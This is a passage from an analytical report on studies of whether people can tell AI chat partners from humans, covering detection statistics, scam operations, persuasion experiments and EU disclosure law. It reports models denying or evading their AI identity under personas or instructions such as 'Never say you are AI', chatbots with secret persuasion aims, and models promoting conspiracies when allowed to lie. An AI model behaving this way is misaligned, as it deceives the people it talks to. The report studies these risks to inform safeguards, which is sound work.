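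The judge's freedom to choose questions also matters. When the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, began in 1991, judges could discuss only one topic with each partner, and the partner chose it, according to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). A judge might learn less in an hour under that rule than in five minutes of unrestricted questioning.

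### How evidence adds up

Suppose each exchange gives the judge one small clue, and the clues are independent of each other. If the judge adds up n of them, the gap between the average human and the average AI becomes n times as large. The random variation grows too, but only by a factor of √n, because variances add up and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing one by the other gives

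d′ from n clues = √n × d′ from one clue

Tripling the length of a conversation therefore multiplies d′ by √3, or about 1.7, and doubling d′ takes a conversation four times as long. The next table applies this square-root rule to the d′ of 0.34 that judges achieved against GPT-4 in 2024.

| Length of conversation | d′ | Accuracy in a three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.34 | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 0.59 | 66% |
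| 1 hour | 1.18 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1.67 | 88% |

If the clues differ in strength, the judge's d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. One clue with a d′ of 3 helps the judge as much as 900 clues with a d′ of 0.1 each, so a judge can learn more from one good question than from hours of chat.

The rule assumes that each new exchange adds something new, which small talk often doesn't. A partner who sounds natural about films will probably sound natural about music. If any two clues have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

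d′ from n clues = √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)) × d′ from one clue

If the correlation between clues is 0.2, ten clues multiply d′ by 1.9 and a hundred by 2.2, compared with 3.2 and 10 if the clues were independent. A judge whose clues are this correlated gains almost nothing by staying on the same subjects after the first few minutes.

The rule also fails when judges make up their minds early, because they may stop asking useful questions or treat everything afterwards as confirmation. If judges mistake signs of a human for signs of an AI and vice versa, more evidence makes them less accurate. Judges who pick the real person 40% of the time after five minutes would do so 33% of the time after fifteen, if the later clues misled them as much as the earlier ones.

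### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated their three-party test with a 15-minute limit to address the objection that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games. Judges couldn't finish early. The median conversation contained 22 messages, so a judge typically read about 11 replies from each partner. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

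GPT-4.5 won 76% of its five-minute games with Prolific workers, 17 points more than the best AI won when games lasted ten minutes longer. The extra time may not explain the difference, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer games and GPT-5 took its place. Jones and Bergen had also picked the persona prompt for its success with the earlier models, and it may have suited GPT-5 less well. Only LLaMa and ELIZA played at both lengths with judges from Prolific. The intervals and p-values below are new calculations from the published counts.

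| AI | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes | Fall in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) | 9 (−2 to 20) | 0.11 |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) | 11 (−2 to 23) | 0.10 |

Neither fall is statistically significant by itself. Their average is 10 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18 (p ≈ 0.02), which is modest evidence that judges did better in the longer games. The p-value overstates the strength of this evidence because the calculation treats games by the same judge as independent. Judges also were not randomly assigned to a game length. The 15-minute study came later, with different people, who played four rounds instead of eight.

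ELIZA's result fits the square-root rule closely. Judges identified the human in 73% of the five-minute games against ELIZA. With 22 messages instead of 8, the rule predicts 84%, and judges were right 83% of the time.

Judges in the five-minute games chose LLaMa more often than the real person. If later messages had misled them equally, LLaMa's win rate should have risen to about 73%, but it fell to 56%. Judges may have found better clues later on. It is also possible that the extra messages contained no useful clues, but judges gave them as much weight as the first ones, which diluted their mistaken first impression. LLaMa's win rate would then have fallen to about 59%, close to what Jones and Bergen observed. A fall towards 50% can therefore mean that judges became less sure of a wrong idea, without getting better at recognising the human.

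Jones and Bergen conclude that their original findings "are not an artifact of time pressure" and that the models' ability to converse is robust to much longer interactions. The first claim is well supported. Prolific workers given three times as long were right in only 67 of 151 games against LLaMa. The data rule out a true accuracy above about 52% against LLaMa and about 49% against GPT-5, so these judges did at best barely better than chance.

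The claim of robustness goes too far if it means that length makes no difference to the win rate, because the data are compatible with LLaMa's win rate falling by 20 points. Detecting a fall of 9 points with 80% power would take about 450 games at each length, three times as many as LLaMa played. The students, who were better judges than the Prolific workers, also didn't take part in the longer version. They picked the human over LLaMa 55% of the time in five minutes, and by the square-root rule 22 messages would raise that only to about 58%.

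Games in the five-minute studies varied in length, and Jones and Bergen found that judges tended to be slightly more accurate overall in longer ones, though not significantly (p = 0.17). Longer games went with higher accuracy against LLaMa (p = 0.013) but lower accuracy against ELIZA (p = 0.038). The number of messages showed similar patterns, none significant.

These correlations are weak evidence of what extra time does, because judges in the five-minute studies could stop whenever they liked. A judge who recognises ELIZA after two replies has no reason to continue, so struggling judges are overrepresented in the longer games. That could produce ELIZA's negative correlation even if time helps every judge. LLaMa's positive correlation might arise because careful judges are both slower and more accurate. In the 15-minute study nobody could stop early, and the number of messages had no detectable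 effect on accuracy (all p-values above 0.5). But the number of messages also depends on how fast people type, and a fast typist isn't necessarily a good judge. Assigning each game a random length would remove both problems.

### Games with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and all but one of their judges identified GPT-4-Turbo, after about 14 minutes on average. Only 4 of the 74 games, including those between a man and a woman, ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing at least 14 to 23 minutes when the benchmark is chance, and 24 to 34 minutes when researchers also run the game between a man and a woman. These recommendations are based on how long judges chose to talk, not on any measurement of how accuracy grows with time.

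In the other half of the same study, judges who had to tell the man from the woman did no better than chance, although they talked for 24 minutes on average. This is good reason to doubt that length explains the judges' accuracy in spotting the machine, since extra time doesn't help when a conversation contains few usable clues. The study also found no link between length and accuracy, but that is weaker evidence against an effect of length. Judges tend to talk longer when they find a case hard, which could hide a benefit, and they gave only one wrong verdict in the games with the machine, so an effect there would have been almost impossible to detect.

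By the square-root rule, going from 5 to 14 minutes would raise accuracy against the GPT-4 of the 2024 test from about 60% to 66%. Reaching 97% would take more than five hours. Several other differences could have contributed to the gap:

- The model was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers chose because it cost less than GPT-4.
- Its prompt asked for formal language and also for frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination in a chat between students.
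- The prompt told the model to delay its answers, which a language model can't do merely by writing text. If the software added no delay of its own, speed alone could have given the AI away.
- Judges and human partners belonged to the same university in New Zealand, and those in the machine games were 22 years old on average. The AI claimed to be a student there, so judges could test it on things that both they and the human partner knew.
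- Everyone played in a laboratory, after practising with a dummy chatbot and answering a question about their role. The researchers excluded eight games in which someone had still misunderstood it.

GPT-4o with the plain prompt is probably a better comparison than the carefully disguised GPT-4 of 2024. Students picked the human over it in 45 of 54 five-minute games, or 83%. By the rule, extending those conversations from a typical 4.2 minutes to 14 would raise accuracy to about 96%. A weakly disguised AI and a longer conversation could therefore have produced the result together, with the weak disguise accounting for most of it.

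*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also describes a smaller study by Restrepo Echavarría, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 WhatsApp games of about seven minutes. Restrepo Echavarría thinks a test must last at least five minutes to be even minimally serious. Giunti replies that Turing's five minutes were a maximum. He thinks the judge should ideally decide when to stop, as in the New Zealand games, but that a practical experiment needs a limit.

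### Reading more of the same conversation

Zhang and colleagues controlled length more directly by choosing how much of a conversation each judge read. They cut conversations to the first 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 24 messages and gave 250 judges 20 random fragments each. Judges recognised people only very slightly more often in longer fragments and mistook AIs for people slightly less often, whereas the square-root rule predicts that d′ should be 2.8 times as large for 24 messages as for 3. Length mattered most when GPT-3 Curie, an early and rather weak model, was talking to a copy of itself.

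The assigned topics probably explain much of this, because neither side was trying to find out whether the other was a human or an AI, and twenty-four messages about films provide largely correlated clues.

In the same researchers' live games, judges could ask whatever they wanted, and they were right every time after an average of only 2.5 exchanges. But ten games are too few to be strong evidence for free questioning. The human posed as an AI in three of them, which leaves seven of the usual kind, and seven correct verdicts out of seven are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%.

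Wu and colleagues report a much steeper effect of length. Judges compared a conversation involving GPT-4 with one between two people, and picked GPT-4 as the human 52% of the time after 3 turns, 39% after 10 and 13% after 110. But in the 110-turn conversations, GPT-4 wrote the first 100 turns itself, playing both sides. A person joined only for the last ten, and the judges assessed only those.

Judges of the 10-turn and 110-turn versions thus saw equally long conversations, yet their d′ was about 0.4 for the 10-turn version and 1.6 for the 110-turn version. It rose because GPT-4's writing had drifted away from the style of the person it was imitating, for example by using longer messages, and not because the judges had accumulated more clues. A real person's replies might have kept it closer to the original style, and newer models may drift less than those of early 2024. Still, a long conversation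 can expose an AI because its imitation gets worse, as well as because the judge has more time.

### Hours and days

The most demanding well-known plan for a long test dates from 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours of interviews per judge. The computer has to meet two conditions:

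1. At least two of the three judges call it human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Only the first condition depends on how readily judges say "human". With three judges, though, chance strongly affects both. If judges ranked all four candidates at random, as they might with a perfect imitator, the computer would meet the second condition only 56% of the time. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how to combine them.

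A two-hour conversation also tests whether an AI can remember what it has said about itself, because the judge has time to return to any detail and look for a contradiction. A five-minute chat barely tests this, and the AI needs only a name, a job and a plausible manner. Under the rules of the wager, all candidates may invent their life stories, so an untrue answer alone does not show that a candidate is an AI.

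When contact lasts several days, the partner also has to remember the other person's life, know that a night has passed, and sometimes write first. Gressel and colleagues built a system to do this for their week-long study of simulated romance scams, in which 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with one human and one AI. Each morning the software gave the AI its character, a plan for the day, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. The system also added typing errors and delays, restarted the conversation after a long silence and kept the AI offline at night.

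The AI's memory still failed at times. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it had already talked to. Participants, who believed that both partners were people, readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or 105 minutes over the week. Applied to the d′ of 0.34 from the 2024 test, the square-root rule predicts that 19 of 22 people would pick out the AI after 105 minutes. Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 did. The close match is partly luck, because the AI and the participants were different from those in the 2024 test.

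Long contact also builds attachment. On the final questionnaires, participants trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007). At the end of the week, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app, and 46% installed the AI's app while 18% installed the human's. The two partners recommended different apps, so trust may not explain the whole gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and without the experience of real scammers. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 dropped out. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest, but people whom neither partner had won over would also be the most likely to leave.

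Gressel and colleagues made the AI's task much easier by banning voice messages, phone calls and video, following the methods of real scammers. Outside an experiment, someone who has been writing to a stranger for a week will often suggest a call or a meeting. The judge is then asking for something a text program can't do, rather than assessing how the partner writes. In terms of the square-root rule, that request can provide a single clue that outweighs hundreds of small ones.

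Refusing a call is stronger evidence of an impostor than of an AI, since a human scammer with a false identity also has reason to avoid one. Even a brief video call is weak evidence of who is writing, since some scam operations fake the call or use a stand-in. Memory lapses are ambiguous too, because several workers may take turns writing as the same invented person.

The conversation partner may be both human and AI. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. A common routine was to paste in the victim's messages and copy out a reply, so a person chose what to send and ChatGPT wrote much of it.

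## From detection figures to the risk of deception by agents

Researchers often present detection figures as evidence of danger. Jones and Bergen wrote that their 2024 results suggest "deception by current AI systems may go undetected". In the three-party paper, they rightly call the Turing test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people, because a judge who picks the AI ends up with a false belief. Detection studies can't establish the bigger claim that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, will use this ability to harm people. That also depends on numbers these studies don't measure.

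### The missing terms

The harm that agents do by posing as humans is roughly a product of six terms:

harm = people reached × share to whom the agent poses as human × share who stay unaware × extra share who act on the false belief × share of those acts that other safeguards don't stop × average loss

A detection study estimates only the third term, usually with judges who know they may be talking to an AI. The fourth term is the share of people who would do something harmful if they believed the partner was human, minus the share who would do it even if they knew it was an AI. The subtraction excludes people who would send money to a scammer either way, because the disguise did not cause their loss.

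In every column of the next table, the share of people who don't realize they are talking to an AI is 54%, GPT-4's pass rate in the 2024 test. All the other numbers are invented.

| | Shop's help desk | Investment scam | Same scam, stricter banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Agent poses as human | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Stay unaware | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Act because of the false belief | 1% | 2% | 2% |
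| Not stopped by other safeguards | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| Average loss | $40 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $10,800 | $3.24 million | $54,000 |

The help desk and the scam each leave 54,000 people with a false belief, but the scam costs them 300 times as much. Banks that stop nearly all the scam payments prevent most of that loss, even if people get no better at recognising AIs. Training that halved the share of unaware people would halve the total in every column, but a scammer could cancel the improvement by writing to twice as many people.

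The formula also requires its terms to be unrelated, because it multiplies averages. If everyone who would send money is among the 54% who stay unaware, 2,000 people act on the scam instead of 1,080, and the formula underestimates the harm by almost half.

### Able to pass as human or inclined to

In their tests, Jones and Bergen told every language model, including those without a persona, to convince the judge that it was human. The win rates therefore measure the models' capability to pose as humans when told to. How often agents do so in practice also depends on their propensity to deceive without being asked and on instructions from the operator, the person or company that deploys them.

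Three recent projects measured whether models admit to being AIs. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six text models 20 versions of the question "Are you an AI?" under 35 sets of instructions. *RealityTest* used questions that people from 49 countries had written or spoken. It tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, then tested the three best of each kind under more conditions. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models about their expertise, with questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?", and counted the answers that acknowledged being an AI, without ever asking directly whether they were AIs.

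| Share of answers that disclose the AI | No persona or role | Persona or role | Told to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, text | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Below 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep | 99.8–99.9% | 36% | Not tested |

Most models readily admit to being AIs when they act as plain assistants, but much less often when they have a human character to play. Across all 17 text models in *RealityTest*, the disclosure rate while playing such a character ranged from 8% to 92%, with GPT-4o at 13%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 66% and GPT-5.1 at 86%. The remaining answers include evasive ones as well as false claims to be human, so GPT-4o didn't necessarily lie 87% of the time.

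A scammer can suppress a model's disclosure that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed this in close to 90% of cases when given no role, but in fewer than 5% when its instructions included "Never say you are AI". When Gausen and colleagues tried to counter such instructions by adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked", disclosure stayed below 25%.

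A model's propensity to deceive matters more when the operator doesn't intend to deceive. A company that gives its assistant a human name and a job without thinking about disclosure may find that the assistant avoids saying whether it is an AI. This is easier to fix. Diep's neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the figure to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

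Even a fully honest model helps only people who ask. The participants who supplied the questions for *RealityTest* imagined a conversation and wrote or said what they would say next to find out whether their partner was an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their responses. At that rate, direct questions would reveal the AI in about 28% of cases if the model answers 92% of those questions honestly, and in about 2% if it answers 8% honestly. People who don't suspect they are talking to an AI will ask less often. Direct questions were also rarer in dating scenarios, probably because asking could offend a human match.

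None of these studies measured how often an agent would pose as a human on its own initiative because it helped with some other task. To find out, researchers would have to give agents tasks in which a human identity is useful, without mentioning that identity in the instructions, and count how often the agents claim to be human.

### False beliefs about identity, aims and facts

An AI can deceive people about being an AI, about what it is trying to achieve, or about the facts it presents. Detection studies measure only the first. A user who knows that the partner is an AI can still be deceived about its aims or the facts.

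Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot with a hidden aim. They built a general-purpose chatbot app, and 3,160 American voters used it for at least four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

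The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. Everyone knew the chatbot was an AI, so a detection study of this app would have found nearly perfect detection even though users were being misled about the app's purpose.

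The two groups received very different amounts of argument, so the small effect doesn't show that hiding an aim makes an argument less convincing. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants in the hidden-aim group never encountered the topic. When it came up, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

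Velez and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and their figures show that the secret instructions did poorly at both. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If hearing an argument had moved opinions as much as the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, five times what they found. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the arguments heard more of them, but their opinions didn't move further.

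A hidden aim worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In another part of the study, participants had an incentive to talk to the chatbot about social media. Some used a version secretly instructed to present social media more positively, and others used a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. So how rarely the subject came up and how brief the remarks were probably limited the effect in the main experiment more than the secrecy did.

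Users whose chatbot had secret instructions also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Each difference was about an eighth of a standard deviation. These results show that people can detect a hidden aim to some extent. This ability is separate from recognising an AI and needs its own measurements.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory. People whose model had promoted the theory also reported more trust in AI than those whose model had debunked it. Labelling the model as AI would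 not have prevented these effects, but instructing it to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that although studies find AIs more persuasive than human experts, nobody has found evidence of such persuasion in the real world. This is a useful warning against treating a capability as a harm. The argument is weaker for impersonation, because people who never find out that they were talking to an AI can't report it. In the UK survey for *RealityTest*, people seldom mentioned fraud or impersonation when describing times they were unsure whether a partner was an AI. Such cases may be rare, or the successful ones may have left the victims with no doubts.

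### Whether knowing makes a difference

If people would act the same way whether or not they knew their partner was an AI, the disguise adds no harm, even if it fools everyone. This seems close to true for written arguments. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies that moved their views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as the work of an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

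Conversations may be similar. In a study by Boissin and colleagues, the "expert" condition led many participants to think that GPT-4o was a person. They found that the dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people perceived the AI as human.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, more willing to share it and less hostile towards the other side when they thought the view came from an AI. A political campaign might therefore persuade fewer opponents if its agents posed as humans, which would make the fourth term in the formula negative.

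Relationships are different from arguments because they depend on closeness, and in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the label "AI" made people feel less close to a partner and write shorter replies. A romance scam relies on that closeness, and a victim who hopes to meet the partner has little reason to continue after learning that the partner is an AI. No experiment described here has measured how much compliance falls when a victim learns this. Participants in the week-long study by Gressel and colleagues believed that both partners were human, so measuring the effect of that belief would require another group who knew that they were writing to an AI.

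People who know that a message comes from an AI may also decline to read it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after requiring people to take part in the exchange, and ignores whether they regard such outreach as legitimate. An experiment that pays people to finish a conversation can't show how many would have left without the payment. Disguising an AI as a human may therefore do more to start and prolong a conversation than to make the AI's arguments convincing.

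Posing as human can also make an agent less persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AIs were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could produce large amounts of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. An agent posing as human has to accept similar limits, since long, instant and well-informed replies would give it away. The persona that won 73% of Jones and Bergen's games wrote like a slangy 19-year-old, and that convincingly human style would probably be poorly suited to arguing about economic policy.

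The most persuasive AI and the hardest AI to detect may therefore be different systems, or the same system with different prompts. Multiplying the best persuasion result by the best pass rate would exaggerate the danger of any single agent.

### What an operator can choose

A detection study reports an average over its judges, but an operator can choose targets who are easier to deceive than average. The operator can also test many prompts and keep the best, as researchers do.

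Romance scammers routinely choose their targets. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that workers first contact people in bulk, for example by pretending to have the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they collect each person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. They look for people who have money and show signs of being easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, and drop the rest. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, tasks that consist mostly of text conversation.

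Even an AI that most people recognise can be useful to a scammer. If 95% of people identify it within a day and stop replying, a scammer who writes to 10,000 people still has 500 who continue, and the 95% detection rate no longer applies to them.

Being caught also costs the operator little. Workers often set up a profile with a purchased identity that costs $70 to $100. If one target in 1,000 eventually loses $10,000, and each profile reaches 50 people before someone exposes it, the operator takes in an average of $500 per profile. A study in which each judge meets one AI can't measure this, because its design doesn't include an operator who starts again under a new name.

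### Repeated contacts and alert groups

Repetition can also work against the operator, since each contact gives the person another chance to notice something. If the chance of noticing is d each time, and the contacts are independent, the chance of staying unaware after k contacts is

(1 − d)ᵏ

With d at 50%, only 3% of people are still unaware after five contacts. This assumes that contacts with the same person are independent, but they seldom are, because some people are more alert than others. The next table compares a population in which everyone notices half the time with one in which half the people notice 80% of the time and the other half 20%. In both populations, an average of 50% notice at the first contact.

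| Contacts | Still unaware, everyone alike | Still unaware, mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% |

In the mixed population, alert people notice the AI first, so those still unaware are increasingly the ones who rarely notice. After ten contacts, more than 50 times as many people are still unaware as the simple formula predicts. Independence also fails if a person decides after the first conversation that the partner is human and stops checking, or if the AI's only weakness is one that a particular person will never recognise.

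Counting any moment of suspicion as a detection would be misleading, because suspicions about real people accumulate too. Judges in the 2024 test called GPT-4 an AI in 46% of games and real people in 33%. If verdicts were independent, someone who judged each partner five times at those rates would suspect GPT-4 at least once in 95% of cases and a real person in 86%. Repeated contact helps only if people combine the evidence, as in the square-root rule, instead of reacting to each doubt separately.

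An AI agent is more likely to be detected when it addresses a group than when it addresses one person. If an account posts to 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of recognising it as an AI and saying so, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. That person can then warn the others, so a low individual detection rate may be enough to protect a forum.

The Zurich researchers' experiment on Reddit shows that this calculation can be far from reality. If each of the 1,061 posts their AI accounts replied to had carried a 1% chance of a public accusation, we would expect about 11 accusations, but the researchers reported none. If the posts were independent, that result rules out a chance above about 0.3% per post. An accusation also has to convince other people, which is difficult on a forum where users sometimes accuse real people of being bots.

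Readers' shared misconceptions weaken this protection too, and operators can avoid groups altogether. The scam workers encouraged promising targets to move to encrypted messaging apps, supposedly for privacy. According to Gressel and colleagues, this begins to isolate the target and takes the conversation outside the social media platform's safeguards. Other readers also can't notice what the target has missed.

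### What detection figures are good for

A detection study is good evidence that an AI can imitate a human under the conditions tested. GPT-4.5 with a persona persuaded most judges that it was the human in five-minute text chats. That is enough to reject a security plan that assumes people will recognise an AI in a short chat, although it doesn't predict how many people an agent will harm.

Detection studies can also compare systems if the judges, human comparators, time limits and effort spent on prompts are the same. They can compare prompts in the same way, as the three-party games did by testing systems with and without a persona.

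Tracking detection over time is harder because the judges change along with the AIs. Jones and Bergen expect that as people's opinion of AI improves, they will mistake real humans for AIs more often. An AI's pass rate could then fall from one year to the next even if the AI had become no easier to tell from a person. Sensitivity is a better measure, and repeated tests of an unchanged program such as ELIZA can help reveal changes in the judges. Commercial models make poor reference points because companies withdraw them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

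The same methods can test whether a warning or a course improves detection, which matters because advice can go out of date. In the 2024 test by Jones and Bergen, judges who asked about human experiences were right in 75% of games, compared with about 60% overall. In the later three-party games, such questions were among the least effective. Both results are only correlations, but they suggest that a course that works would need retesting with newer models.

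### The EU's duty to disclose

The European Union has chosen to require disclosure rather than rely on people's ability to detect AIs. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

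The European Commission has also written guidelines on how to interpret the duty. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

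The duty covers only part of the problem. It applies when an AI communicates with a person directly, not through a human intermediary. The scam workers who paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and copy out its replies would therefore seem to fall outside Article 50(1), though fraud is illegal anyway. The duty also requires disclosing only that the system is an AI, so the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income would have complied by saying so.

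An AI counts as "obvious" if it would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the provider first considers who is likely to use the system, including people outside the intended audience, and then how well informed and observant an average member of that group is. For an AI companion, the group includes elderly people, minors and people with disabilities. The Commission wants the exception for obvious AI read narrowly. Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, a law firm's commentary, advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants won't qualify.

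If forewarned judges who are trying to spot an AI can't do so, it is hardly obvious to a customer with a billing problem. But when such judges succeed, that doesn't show that the AI would be obvious to a customer. The judges in New Zealand identified GPT-4-Turbo almost every time, after an average of about 14 minutes in which they had little else to think about, whereas a customer needs to know at the first message.

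Reports from everyday life are more relevant. In the UK survey for *RealityTest*, about 90% of the experiences of uncertainty that people described involved commercial settings, mainly customer service. This supports Reed Smith's advice on help desks, although people may remember confusing cases better than clear ones.

The best direct evidence would come from people who resemble the system's real users and who see its actual opening screen or hear its first words, without a label or a warning. Researchers would then ask them who or what they thought they were dealing with. Some participants would need to deal with a human employee through the same interface. Otherwise, people who assume that every help desk is automated would be counted as having detected the AI.

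In describing the test, the Commission doesn't say what share of people must recognise the AI. After chatting with HeartBot, 66% of users chose "artificial agent" when asked what it was. A company could argue that the average user had therefore recognised it, while a regulator could reply that a third had not. The restrictive reading favours the regulator, particularly since a notice is such a small burden on the company.

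## A design for a sound detection study

An imaginary company wants to know whether ordinary adults can tell its AI support agent from a human one. The plan below would answer this with about 450 judges, 260 human comparators and 1,800 typed chats. All the results are also imaginary, and the sample sizes are new calculations.

### The claim and the conditions

The researchers first write down a claim that the data could contradict: "Adults can't tell this agent, with this prompt, from a trained person in a typed support chat." They define "can't tell" as accuracy within 5 percentage points of chance. For a judge who favors neither answer, 55% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 0.25, so the claim holds if the true d′ lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

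A customer sees one support agent at a time, so this claim needs a two-party test. A three-party test would suit a different claim, for example that the agent seems as human as the company's staff when people see both side by side.

The researchers randomly assign judges to one of three groups:

- *Unwarned.* About half of the partners are AIs, and nobody mentions AI.
- *Warned, half.* About half of the partners are AIs, and the judges know this.
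- *Warned, quarter.* About a quarter of the partners are AIs, and the judges know this.

Half of each group has chats of up to 5 minutes and the other half up to 15, which makes six cells of 75 judges. Crossing warning, knowledge of the share of AIs, and chat length would make eight cells, but telling unwarned judges the share would also warn them that some partners are AIs. The software picks each partner independently at random because, if judges knew that exactly two of their four partners were AIs, their verdict on one would constrain their verdicts on the others.

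A 5% share would be closer to many real settings, but it would take about five times as many chats as an even mix to estimate d′ with the same precision. A 25% share would take only a third more chats than an even mix.

### Judges, human comparators and AIs

Each judge plays a customer of a fictional broadband company in four chats, each with a different partner. The customer has one problem in a short chat, such as a double charge, and three in a long chat, so that the extra time has a purpose. Judges earn a small bonus for every problem solved.

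The question about AI comes only after the fourth chat, because asking it earlier would warn the unwarned group. Judges first answer the open questions about suspicion described earlier. All judges then learn that correct answers earn a bonus, see the four transcripts again, and rate each partner on a six-point scale from "certainly an AI" to "certainly a human". The question's wording has to be the same for everyone and mention both possibilities, since people in *Beyond pass or fail* did much better when they looked for GPT-5's answer than when they looked for the human's.

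The human comparators have worked in customer service and get 20 minutes of training with the company's manual. The AI has the same manual in its prompt. Comparators earn the same bonus as judges for each solved problem, and nobody asks them to prove that they are human, because real support staff don't try to. The software blocks pasting so that comparators can't easily use a chatbot to write their replies. It also delays the AI's messages to match the comparators' typing speed.

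The researchers must decide beforehand what the agent does when a customer asks whether it is a bot. If the company's agent would say yes, the agent in the study should too, and those chats should stay in the data. Removing them would make the agent look harder to detect than it is.

If the company already has a prompt, the study uses that one. Otherwise, the researchers pilot five prompts, running 40 chats per prompt with people who won't take part in the main study. They use the best one unchanged in the main study and report that they tried five. Giunti criticises Restrepo Echavarría's ten WhatsApp games for relying on a single prompt and so few verdicts. He calculates that nine correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 99%.

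The tested agent takes part in 70% of the AI chats, or about 525. Two other AIs take the rest, to check whether the study can detect differences at all. One is a scripted bot that matches keywords to stock answers. It is easy to detect and has 75 chats. The other is an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and keep) with a plain prompt. It is moderately hard to detect, and was chosen because pilot judges detected it with a d′ of about 0.5. Its 150 chats give the study a better than 95% chance of detecting a d′ of that size.

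### The regression

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to estimate d′ and c with a probit regression, which is a regression on the z scale. Their examples concern lies, but the method works just as well for AIs. Its simplest form is

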